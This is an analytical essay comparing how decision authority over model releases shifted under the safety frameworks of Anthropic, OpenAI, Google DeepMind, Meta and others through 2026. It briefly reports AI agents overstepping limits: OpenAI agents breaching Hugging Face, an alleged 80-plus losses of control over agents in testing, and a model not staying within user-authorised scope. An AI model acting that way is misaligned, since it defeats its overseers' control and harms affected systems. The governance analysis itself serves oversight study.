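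In July, version 3.4 narrowed internal access to the unredacted report. Anthropic had promised it to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version to everyone else with regular clearance. Anthropic's reason was that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing organisation. The company had 5,300 employees by November, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so 200 would be just under 4% of them.

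That revision did not change who makes any decision. The people who lost access never had a vote, but they could object, and Anthropic relies on staff objections to catch a public report that omits too much. Two hundred well-chosen readers might catch such omissions as well as several thousand would. But the policy doesn't say who chooses the readers, and a list made up mostly of people who worked on the report would be a poor check on it.

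Staff who object have better protection than they would if they could report only to the RSO. They can report anonymously, at least one recipient must be an executive who doesn't answer to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's conduct must reach a member of the board.

### The argument over discretion

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made its original promises, argued for rewriting the policy. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and public goals a better approach. This approach leaves the judgement to the people who have the evidence in front of them. A rule written in 2023 may force a bad decision in 2026, when executives will know things that its drafters didn't.

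The blogger thezvi called the rewrite a broken promise but credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly. In a second post, he counted the veto points for the chief executive, the chief science officer (Kaplan), the board and the trust among the few parts of version 3.0 likely to matter. But because Anthropic could change the contents at any time, he thought the policy ultimately depended on trust in the company.

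Anthropic's management can't rewrite the policy alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them and has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In practice, this process has not been much of an obstacle. Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.4 in 134 days, and three of the five altered the threshold for automated AI research. Several changes addressed fair questions about ambiguous wording, and nothing suggests that the board resisted any of the changes or should have.

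A more serious problem for Karnofsky's position is that the case for discretion depends on who holds it. If executives can weigh the benefits, someone else who can see the same evidence needs to be able to refuse. Version 3 provides that check when the argument is about competitors. It doesn't require anyone else to agree when the executives argue that a model's own benefits outweigh its risks, although they have just as much reason to overrate those benefits.

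Under step 5, the trust can refuse to approve a report that relies on marginal risk, but under the amendment rule, the board only has to consult the trust if it proposes to delete step 5. The same rule applies to every power the trust gained in April, so its ability to protect these powers depends on its influence over the board.

### The threshold declared met in November 2026

The threshold for automated AI research, the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically, was the first real test of these arrangements. A model could meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold could also be met if Anthropic observed *or expected* a doubling of the earlier pace of improvement in AI capabilities, as long as automation plausibly accounted for much of the doubling and the trend seemed likely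 to accelerate further.

Anthropic had tightened the second route in July with version 3.4, which made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company still declared the threshold met four months later, which counts against the suspicion that it had changed the criteria to avoid meeting them.

The evidence in the summer was very close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, as Zinner recounts. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant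 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. When the measurement is this uncertain and this close to the threshold, whether the models are judged to have crossed it depends on who decides.

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October. In the first amendment to the filing, on 2 November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It launched the roadshow for the share sale the same day, according to its *Announcements*, and trading began nine days later.

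In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. This conclusion is compatible with the forecast, despite appearing to contradict it, because it concerns only that model.

The passages that Zinner quotes attribute the determination only to "we". The policy is no more specific, saying that the threshold is met "if we determine" that it is. The chief executive and the RSO are the obvious candidates, given their power over risk assessments and the RSO's power over interpretation, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that they decided. The directors had good reason to know about the determination, because American securities law requires a majority of a company's board to sign a registration statement, in person or through an agent, and makes directors potentially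 liable for errors in it. Signing that statement, however, is not the same as approving a safety judgement.

No public record shows that the board or the trust approved the determination, and the policy did not require them to. It requires their approval only for a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, and the next Risk Report isn't due until February 2027. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The decision therefore seems to have become public through investors' rules before it did through the safety policy.

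Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had "activated" part of its policy. The item is weak evidence because an AI system wrote it and its listed source was the newspaper's headline and introduction. It is consistent with the filing, in which the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, but does not show which part was activated or on whose authority.

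Anthropic's obligations following the determination depend on more judgements of the same kind. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. A forecast about future models might not make any existing model highly capable. If Anthropic has developed, or "will imminently develop", such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must also delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy names nobody to decide whether the forecast models count as imminent or whether Anthropic is that far ahead, so both decisions fall under the RSO's power of interpretation unless the chief executive or the board takes them up.

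That same month the chief executive asked for some of this discretion to move outside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as well as evaluators working inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to host such evaluators voluntarily. They may see evidence early, but version 3.4 gives them no part in a decision. (Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance, which critics quoted by thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, say does not bind its internal deployments at all.)

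### What the trust can do through the board

Outside the safety policy, the LTBT's main power is to choose directors. It holds Class T shares, which carry votes for part of the board but have no economic value. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original design in which the number of directors the trust could elect rose over time. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic. Recent appointees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, who joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

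In the IPO filing, Anthropic states that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). To stop a release it objected to, the trust would have to replace directors and hope that the new ones acted, which would be slow if the model were about to launch.

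NPR counts four of the seven directors, a majority, as the trust's appointees. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's account of the filing, says the trust elects three of the four directly and nominates the seventh director, who may hold the deciding vote. The board's nominating committee must consent before anyone appoints or removes that director, and the founders are expected to control the committee. If this account is right, the trust fills only three seats freely, and the founders have a veto over the fourth.

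Under the stock exchange's rules, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of the board. This exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The exemption has thus helped give the founders a check on how the trust uses its formal power over the board.

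The founders also control most other shareholder votes. Their joint company holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. If their special share counted towards that majority, they wouldn't need any other shareholder's support. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a fight over delaying a model, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

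Getting all seven founders to agree would be hard, and dissolving the trust over a safety dispute would be very public. Influence through the seventh board seat would attract less attention. Suppose the board votes on whether to delete the trust's veto over marginal-risk releases, and a simple majority is enough. If the three directors chosen by the trust oppose the deletion and the three chosen by the shareholders support it, the seventh director, whom the founders had a say in choosing, decides the vote.

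## How has OpenAI changed who decides under its Preparedness Framework?

Under both published versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision about a model, and the board of directors can reverse it. On 17 November 2023, a month before the first version appeared, four members of the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

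The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions than it first appears. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated it for the company, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, but because of a breakdown of trust and not a concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said on a podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If she is right, the directors couldn't have judged whether a particular release was safe, whatever their formal powers. Reversing one release is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and employees would be less likely to revolt over it. Still, the outcome of the earlier confrontation might deter directors from trying.

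### Advice to the chief executive and the board at once

OpenAI had planned the framework before the crisis. In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, OpenAI announced a dedicated Preparedness team and described the framework that would follow. It published the framework on 18 December 2023 and labelled it a beta. Decisions were to go through these steps:

1. The Preparedness team tested models and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board.
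2. The SAG assessed each case, and its chair made any final decision the group needed.
3. The chair forwarded the case to leadership with reasons and proposed next steps, and shared it with the board and the Preparedness team.
4. Leadership made the final decision.
5. The board could reverse that decision or order a different course.

In the third step, the directors received the SAG's advice at about the same time as Altman. ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI's announcement that the SAG would send all reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team, described a similar process in a Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore.

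The testers' monthly report went directly to the board, which made it harder for a chief executive to withhold a warning. The board could also request an independent audit of the test results. But leadership could release a model without waiting for the board's response, and could make the reports less frequent without the board's agreement. The reports were internal, so outsiders can't tell how regularly the board received them.

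### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. By then the board had a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and OpenAI added it to the framework.

| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the SAG and its chair? | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Who receives the SAG's recommendation? | Leadership, with the board and the Preparedness team copied in | Leadership |
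| What does the board receive without asking? | Monthly reports and appropriate documentation | "Visibility into processes", through the SSC |
| Who counts as leadership? | The chief executive or a person he designates | The same |
| Can leadership decide without the SAG? | Yes | Yes |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | The board; the SSC can review decisions |
| Who runs the tests? | The Preparedness team | No team named |
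| What must be true before release? | A post-mitigation score of "medium" or below | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The board can still reverse a decision, but OpenAI removed most of the provisions under which directors would have learned of decisions worth reversing. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require reports from leadership, but a member must first know which report to request.

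OpenAI's revised framework no longer promises that Altman will consult the board about appointments to the Safety Advisory Group, or that his staff will send the board every recommendation. Both may still happen. OpenAI had described such consultation as common for important roles, and directors have powers under corporate law that a safety framework can't remove, including the power to demand information. But management can now decide against either without amending the framework.

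OpenAI justified the revision partly by its faster pace of releases, which required testing methods that scale. That is a good reason to replace a standing scorecard with reports on each release. It doesn't explain why the board should stop receiving copies, since sending a finished report to a few more people causes no delay.

A better defence is that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had taken over the board's work. In September 2024, OpenAI said that leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Four directors assigned to this may well read more closely than a full board would. But management decides what goes into a briefing, whereas under the beta framework the directors were due to receive the same case as Altman.

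Readers could easily have missed the change. The last of the twelve entries in OpenAI's change log for version 2, "Clarify the governance process", describes the SAG's role, but the log does not list the end of the monthly report, the copies for the board or the consultation on appointments.

The new standard for release also looks looser than the old one, because "sufficiently minimize" leaves more to judgement than a score of "medium". But under the beta, leadership made the final decision on changes to the scorecard, so it could have approved a lower score for a model it wanted to release. Version 2 does make leadership's responsibility explicit, by listing "accepting any residual risks" (those that remain once the safeguards are in place) among leadership's tasks.

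### What the advisory group can settle

The revision made the SAG stronger in some respects. The group approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. It also reviews a Capabilities Report for each covered model, and can then determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or recommend deeper testing.

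A separate Safeguards Report covers the protections. The SAG can find them sufficient and recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find them insufficient and recommend changes. But asking for more evidence doesn't stop a release, because OpenAI kept the rule that the SAG cannot "filibuster".

Suppose the SAG determines that a model has reached the High threshold for cyberattacks, and Altman disagrees. OpenAI sends the SAG's *recommendations* to leadership for a final decision, so one could argue that its *determination* stands without leadership's approval. Altman could then decide whether the safeguards were good enough for a High model, but not whether the model was High, and the SAG would have real control over which safeguards apply. On the other reading, leadership makes "all final decisions" and can reject the determination too, which would leave the SAG an adviser throughout.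 The SAG oversees adherence to the framework, which gives it some claim to decide which reading is right. But to rule that its determination stands, it would have to go against Altman, who appoints its members.

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. A member who opposed a launch might need Altman, or an executive he had designated, to renew her term within a year. Under the beta version of the framework, he would have had to consult the board about her successor, and a director might have asked why she was leaving.

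OpenAI also tells the SAG to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. The beta had a similar instruction but added that a pause might be necessary as a last resort, which OpenAI dropped from the passage in version 2. The change probably has little practical effect, though a member arguing for a pause now has less text to cite.

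Altman can still designate someone else to decide. He could pick the head of research, who may understand the evidence better than he does, or an executive whose targets depend on the launch. OpenAI does not require him to tell the board whom he has chosen, announce the choice publicly or choose someone independent of the product.

OpenAI's leadership may also lower the company's requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep OpenAI more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but OpenAI names nobody outside management who must agree. Anthropic needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the argument about rivals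 plays a major role in its decision.

The SAG can also take rivals into account without using that procedure. When it judges whether safeguards are sufficient in an ordinary case, it weighs four things, including the baseline risk from other companies' models. If that baseline is high, the group could decide that modest safeguards are enough. OpenAI would then have relied on marginal risk without lowering a formal requirement, and it is doubtful whether the duty to acknowledge an adjustment would apply.

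Anthropic's main internal check is that two executives must agree before a Risk Report passes, and the board normally hears afterwards. OpenAI needs only one executive's approval, and its main check is the board, which the framework expressly allows to overrule him. OpenAI's arrangement protects better than Anthropic's against a mistake that directors can see and undo in time, but less well when a few days of access, or one theft of the model, would be enough to cause the harm.

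### A board committee that can halt a release

The most important gains in authority at OpenAI came from outside the framework. OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, after disbanding its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Both of the team's leaders had resigned. Altman sat on the committee with three other directors, so he was helping to review the safety of decisions for which he was responsible as chief executive.

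In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI published the committee's recommendations, the first of which was to establish independent governance for safety and security. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, Quartz reported. The committee had already looked at the safety criteria and test results for OpenAI's o1 model.

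OpenAI announced that the committee, "along with the full board", would oversee launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. A power to delay is more useful than a power to reverse, because the committee can use it before anyone outside the company has the model. The wording left some doubt about whether the committee's four members could act without the rest of the board. When OpenAI revised the framework seven months later, it did not mention the power to delay. The revised framework gave the committee visibility, review and the right to require reports, and left the power to reverse decisions with the full board.

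The attorneys general of Delaware and California removed much of that doubt in October 2025. OpenAI needed their consent to restructure, since it is incorporated in Delaware, has its headquarters in California, and was moving a charity's assets into a more conventional company. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls the business, OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out these conditions in her statement of no objection:

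- The SSC stays a committee of the Foundation and oversees safety in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even where the risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
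- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that covers much of the same ground.

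Under the second condition, the committee's power to stop a release does not depend on the thresholds. Even if the SAG finds that a model is below every threshold and Altman wants to launch it, the committee can refuse on the grounds that the tests were poor or that the danger is of a kind nobody listed. The capability thresholds were the same before and after October 2025, but a new body could now overrule everyone who applied them.

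The fourth condition changes how the directors should weigh possible mistakes. A director may not count, on shareholders' behalf, the revenue lost by blocking a safe model, though she may still count the model's benefits to users. But the condition applies to the directors, and most release decisions never reach them as long as the chief executive makes those decisions and nobody objects.

OpenAI would also find these terms harder to drop than a clause in the framework. Altman can approve a new Preparedness Framework on the SAG's recommendation, subject to reversal by the board, but he can't release the company from undertakings to two state governments.

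The committee's independence in practice is harder to judge. When the restructuring took effect, its three members other than Kolter sat on both the Foundation's board and the company's, as did Altman. The Delaware terms gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, was not on the company's board. Like any part-time committee, it also depends on staff for test results.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request that a release be delayed until the company had put particular safeguards in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. It could have influence even if it had never done so.

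A year later, California sued the company whose restructuring it had accepted. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that it couldn't contain them. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these claims.

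If they are broadly true, they expose a weakness in where OpenAI has placed its checks. The incidents happened during research, before there was a release to halt. The SSC's remit covers development as well as deployment, but a committee that meets periodically cannot easily supervise daily experiments. Under version 2, the SAG assesses each covered *deployment*. OpenAI sets a checkpoint for review during development only if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. The people running the experiments therefore make many of the important decisions, without a clear point in the framework at which to ask for review.

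### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to a Next Web article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which was updated with the response on 18 August. A Russian news item, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), repeats the newspaper's account that OpenAI had spread the work on biological and cyber risks among other internal teams, but adds no independent confirmation and omits the denial.

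Both accounts could be honest if the company kept the team's name and some of its staff but moved most of its work elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell which account is fairer without knowing how many people stayed and whom they report to.

The dispute has less bearing on formal decision rights than it would have had two years earlier. Under the beta, the Preparedness team maintained the scorecard, sent the monthly report to the board, argued for new risk categories and could ask the SAG to handle an emergency quickly. If OpenAI had disbanded the team in 2024 without giving these duties to another team, it would have breached its framework. In February 2025 OpenAI still listed the team first when it described its safety work to a summit in Paris, but version 2, published two months later, doesn't mention the team. Since then, OpenAI could have abolished the team without breaching the framework.

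The Safety Advisory Group judges models from a report that somebody else compiles, and version 2 doesn't specify who. Where those people work could still matter a great deal for who has real authority. A separate team whose only job is catastrophic risk has a reason to report bad news, while a tester inside a product group may have to explain to her own manager why the launch should wait. There is also a reasonable argument for spreading the work across groups, since specialists who sit with the security engineers may notice weaknesses that a central team would miss. The effect on decisions depends on who reviews the testers' work and who can change their conclusions, and OpenAI has published neither.

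### A rewrite without a published text

On 18 August 2026, the day after the first reports about the team, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and a new model, Astra, was nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said the breach was not the only reason for the rewrite, since much of the text dated from 2023 and its models were now reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it wrote them, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

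The changes OpenAI described at the time were mostly technical. They included safeguards earlier in development and closer monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. These changes would make the company's practice stricter regardless of who decides.

OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by mid-November, though the evidence is indirect. On 10 November, the newest entries in OpenAI's *Safety* news list were about a tool for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and protections for teenagers. Kumari's mid-November article, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, still described the framework in the terms of version 2, as automated tests backed by deeper assessments. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*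 overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but does not replace it. Until the new text appears, nobody outside OpenAI can know whom it will name as the decision-maker, and version 2 remains the best guide.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a rule would move the judgement from just before a release to the middle of training, and someone would have to decide whether the documentation was good enough. If the rewrite doesn't assign that task, it will fall to Altman under his power to make all final decisions.

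OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, reportedly states that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under version 2, the SAG receives a Capabilities Report for every covered model and makes the determination itself. The wording in the post would reduce the SAG's role from deciding, or at least recommending, to being consulted. Someone else would make the determination, and the SAG would see it only when that person, or someone above them, thought a review worthwhile.

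The blog post can't amend the framework. Under version 2, a change has to go to the SAG for a recommendation and then to leadership for a decision. The post's headings cover sandboxes, monitoring and incident response, not governance, so the phrase may be a loose summary written without decision rights in mind. It could also describe how OpenAI already works or what the rewritten framework will say. The new text should show which explanation is right. If it makes the SAG's review optional, OpenAI will have moved the capability determination away from the group, even if no threshold changes.

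### Who decided about Astra?

Astra strained the existing arrangements before any replacement was ready. Early in August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this preliminary judgement to the company and names no individual or group. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, states, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra was the first model to receive that designation.

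Under version 2, the SAG was responsible for making the determination, and it may have done so. But the "we" in the announcement could mean the SAG, Altman or the company as a whole. Anthropic also wrote "we" when it declared its research threshold met, which likewise left unclear who had decided.

The designation led to a larger decision, which was what a Critical standard should require. For a Critical model, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework doesn't contain one. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. Someone therefore had to set the standard after the model was finished. The framework doesn't assign that task to anyone in particular, so leadership had the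 power to decide unless the SSC or the board stepped in.

OpenAI set out its safeguards for Astra in the September post. They may well be good, but publishing them doesn't establish who judged them sufficient. Keeping development halted until the rewritten framework was out would have been more cautious, though one could reasonably argue that the framework requires only that the company specify its safeguards, in whatever document, and that waiting for the revision would protect nobody.

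On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The release had been planned for October, but in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. It is not publicly known who made the decision to shelve it. Altman and anyone he had designated had the authority to do so. The SAG could have recommended the decision, and the SSC could have required it under the Delaware terms.

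If Altman withheld the model on his own judgement, a different chief executive facing the same test results might release it. That would be less likely if the committee overruled Altman, or if he expected it to. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but makes no such promise about models it decides not to deploy.

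## Who decides at other developers, and has that changed?

Google DeepMind's framework once listed councils that might approve its safety plans but no longer names them, while Meta's has replaced an unnamed "leadership team" with two named officers. Both companies also changed their thresholds in the same revisions, so neither is a clear example of a new decider applying the old rules.

### The councils that dropped out of Google DeepMind's framework

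The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, did not name a decision-maker. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached the threshold in early warning tests for a dangerous capability, "we will formulate a response plan".

Google DeepMind (2025) partly filled this gap in version 2.0. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan, "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also check periodically how the company was carrying out the framework. If a model had reached a capability threshold, the company could not make it generally available until "the appropriate corporate governance body" decided that its safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably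 low, was adequate.

The words "such as" and "and/or" meant that any one of the three councils could approve a plan, and so could a body that wasn't on the list. Judging by their names, two of the councils belonged to the AI lab and the third to its parent company, so a plan might have received quite different scrutiny depending on which body reviewed it. But naming the councils at least let outsiders ask specific questions, such as whether the AGI Safety Council had seen a particular plan.

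Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the governance section and the three councils it named. It no longer required anyone to approve a response plan. It extended the check before deployment to external deployments in general and to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, but assigned the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Unlike a council, which has members and meetings, a function could be a single manager or one step in a launch process. The new wording may only reflect a drafter's preference. Google DeepMind listed the dates of earlier versions without explaining what had changed, so readers had to compare the texts to find that the councils had been removed.

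Google DeepMind restored a governance section in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. The section says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but doesn't identify who holds any of those responsibilities. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement overall but calls this section "thin".

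Under version 3.1, the unnamed function can also now allow a low-risk external deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, without a capability assessment. The function must first find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This is a sensible way to avoid weeks of testing for a tiny release, but it lets the function decide whether a capability determination happens at all.

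Google DeepMind also changed its rule about models that speed up AI research to cover "high-risk" internal deployments instead of "large scale" ones. The new wording targets risk better, since a small team using a model to build security infrastructure could do more damage than thousands of employees using it to write emails. But judging whether a use could enable a severe threat is harder than counting users, and the framework does not assign that judgement to anyone.

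The removal of the approval requirement for response plans may matter more. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each main capability threshold, to warn that a model may soon reach the main one. If a model reaches the alert threshold but the company judges it still far from the danger and its risks acceptable, the response plan may include "updating the alert threshold". Under version 2.0, a governance body would have had to approve such a plan. Under version 3.1, the people who wrote the plan could apparently move the alert threshold on their own authority.

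### Changing the decider without a revision

Suppose that a council of safety researchers acts as Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" in the spring, and that in the autumn the company gives the job to the vice-president responsible for product launches. The framework would still be accurate, so the company would have nothing to revise or record in a change log. An employee who thought the vice-president was too eager to launch could not claim that the company had broken its framework.

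Someone also has to decide which function is appropriate. That person could send one model to the researchers and the next to the vice-president, perhaps because the researchers had objected to the first. Choosing who decides on each model is in some ways a stronger power than making the decision, since it can avoid objections that would otherwise have to be overruled.

Google has reasonable grounds for leaving the names out of its framework. Large companies often merge and rename their committees, so a framework that listed them would soon be out of date. Internal rules may also assign every decision precisely and bind staff more tightly than a public document does. But these are weaker reasons for not publishing a separate list of the current deciders, which Google could update whenever it reorganised.

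G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, took the opposite approach in its 2025 framework. It created a Frontier AI Governance Board and listed the members by office: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. To remove any of these offices from the board, G42 would have to revise the framework or depart from it, so outsiders could notice the change. All four members are company executives, so listing them doesn't make them independent of management.

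Other developers fell between these two in their 2025 frameworks. Microsoft left the final decision on a deployment recommendation to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance, or their delegates. Amazon required its senior leadership to approve safeguards and decide whether to launch. It was more specific about who would receive a report if a model crossed a threshold: the head of the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. xAI planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for reducing each main risk, but that responsibility does not itself include the power to stop a release.

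A phrase like "senior leadership" at least excludes junior staff and outsiders, though it can cover one person or twenty.

### Two officers at Meta

Under the first version of Meta's framework (Meta, 2025), "a leadership team" decided whether to release a model, and "senior-level decision-makers" approved the final assessment of how much a model would help someone carry out an attack. Meta did not say who was in either group or whether the two groups were the same.

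The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026 and names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta's change log records their naming as "responsible decision-makers", but not who decided before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind recorded less when they changed their own governance passages. Meta announced the revision in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous".

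Whether this was an authority shift depends on who belonged to the old leadership team. If several executives had to agree, Meta now needs fewer people's consent. If one executive already decided in practice, the revision mostly recorded the existing arrangement. Meta created the post of chief AI officer in mid-2025, after it had published the first version. The new officer could therefore have taken over release decisions months before the framework mentioned the post, without contradicting the old text.

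Meta's framework is inconsistent about how the two officers share authority. The Chief AI Officer and the director assign a model's risk level before safeguards are applied. At the deployment stage, either may ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. A later passage on accountability, however, requires "the approval of the Chief AI Officer" for deployment.

Read literally, the "or" lets either officer release a model alone, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. Given the later passage, it is more plausible that either officer can hold a model back for more work, but only the Chief AI Officer can approve it. On both readings, the director cannot stop a release that the Chief AI Officer wants.

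The director's best chance to object comes earlier, when the director and the Chief AI Officer assign the risk level. If the Chief AI Officer rates a model "moderate" and the director thinks it is "high", the director can refuse to agree, and the framework has no rule for breaking the tie. But the Chief AI Officer supervises the director and controls the staff, money and computing power available for risk work. Alexandr Wang, who was Chief AI Officer when Meta published the new version, also led the lab that builds Meta's models.

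In some areas, Meta leaves the officers less discretion than other developers do. Its cybersecurity tests start with simple hacking challenges, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If its success rate reaches 75% in any category, the model is provisionally rated "high", and Meta will not go ahead with the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. Otherwise, the model is rated "moderate or lower". Meta's example of a safeguard standard for biological weapons is that a model should respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in a particular test, and to at least 40% when testers use a range of typical attacks. Two decision-makers with the same results would agree on whether the model had passed, though the 40% threshold is arguably too low.

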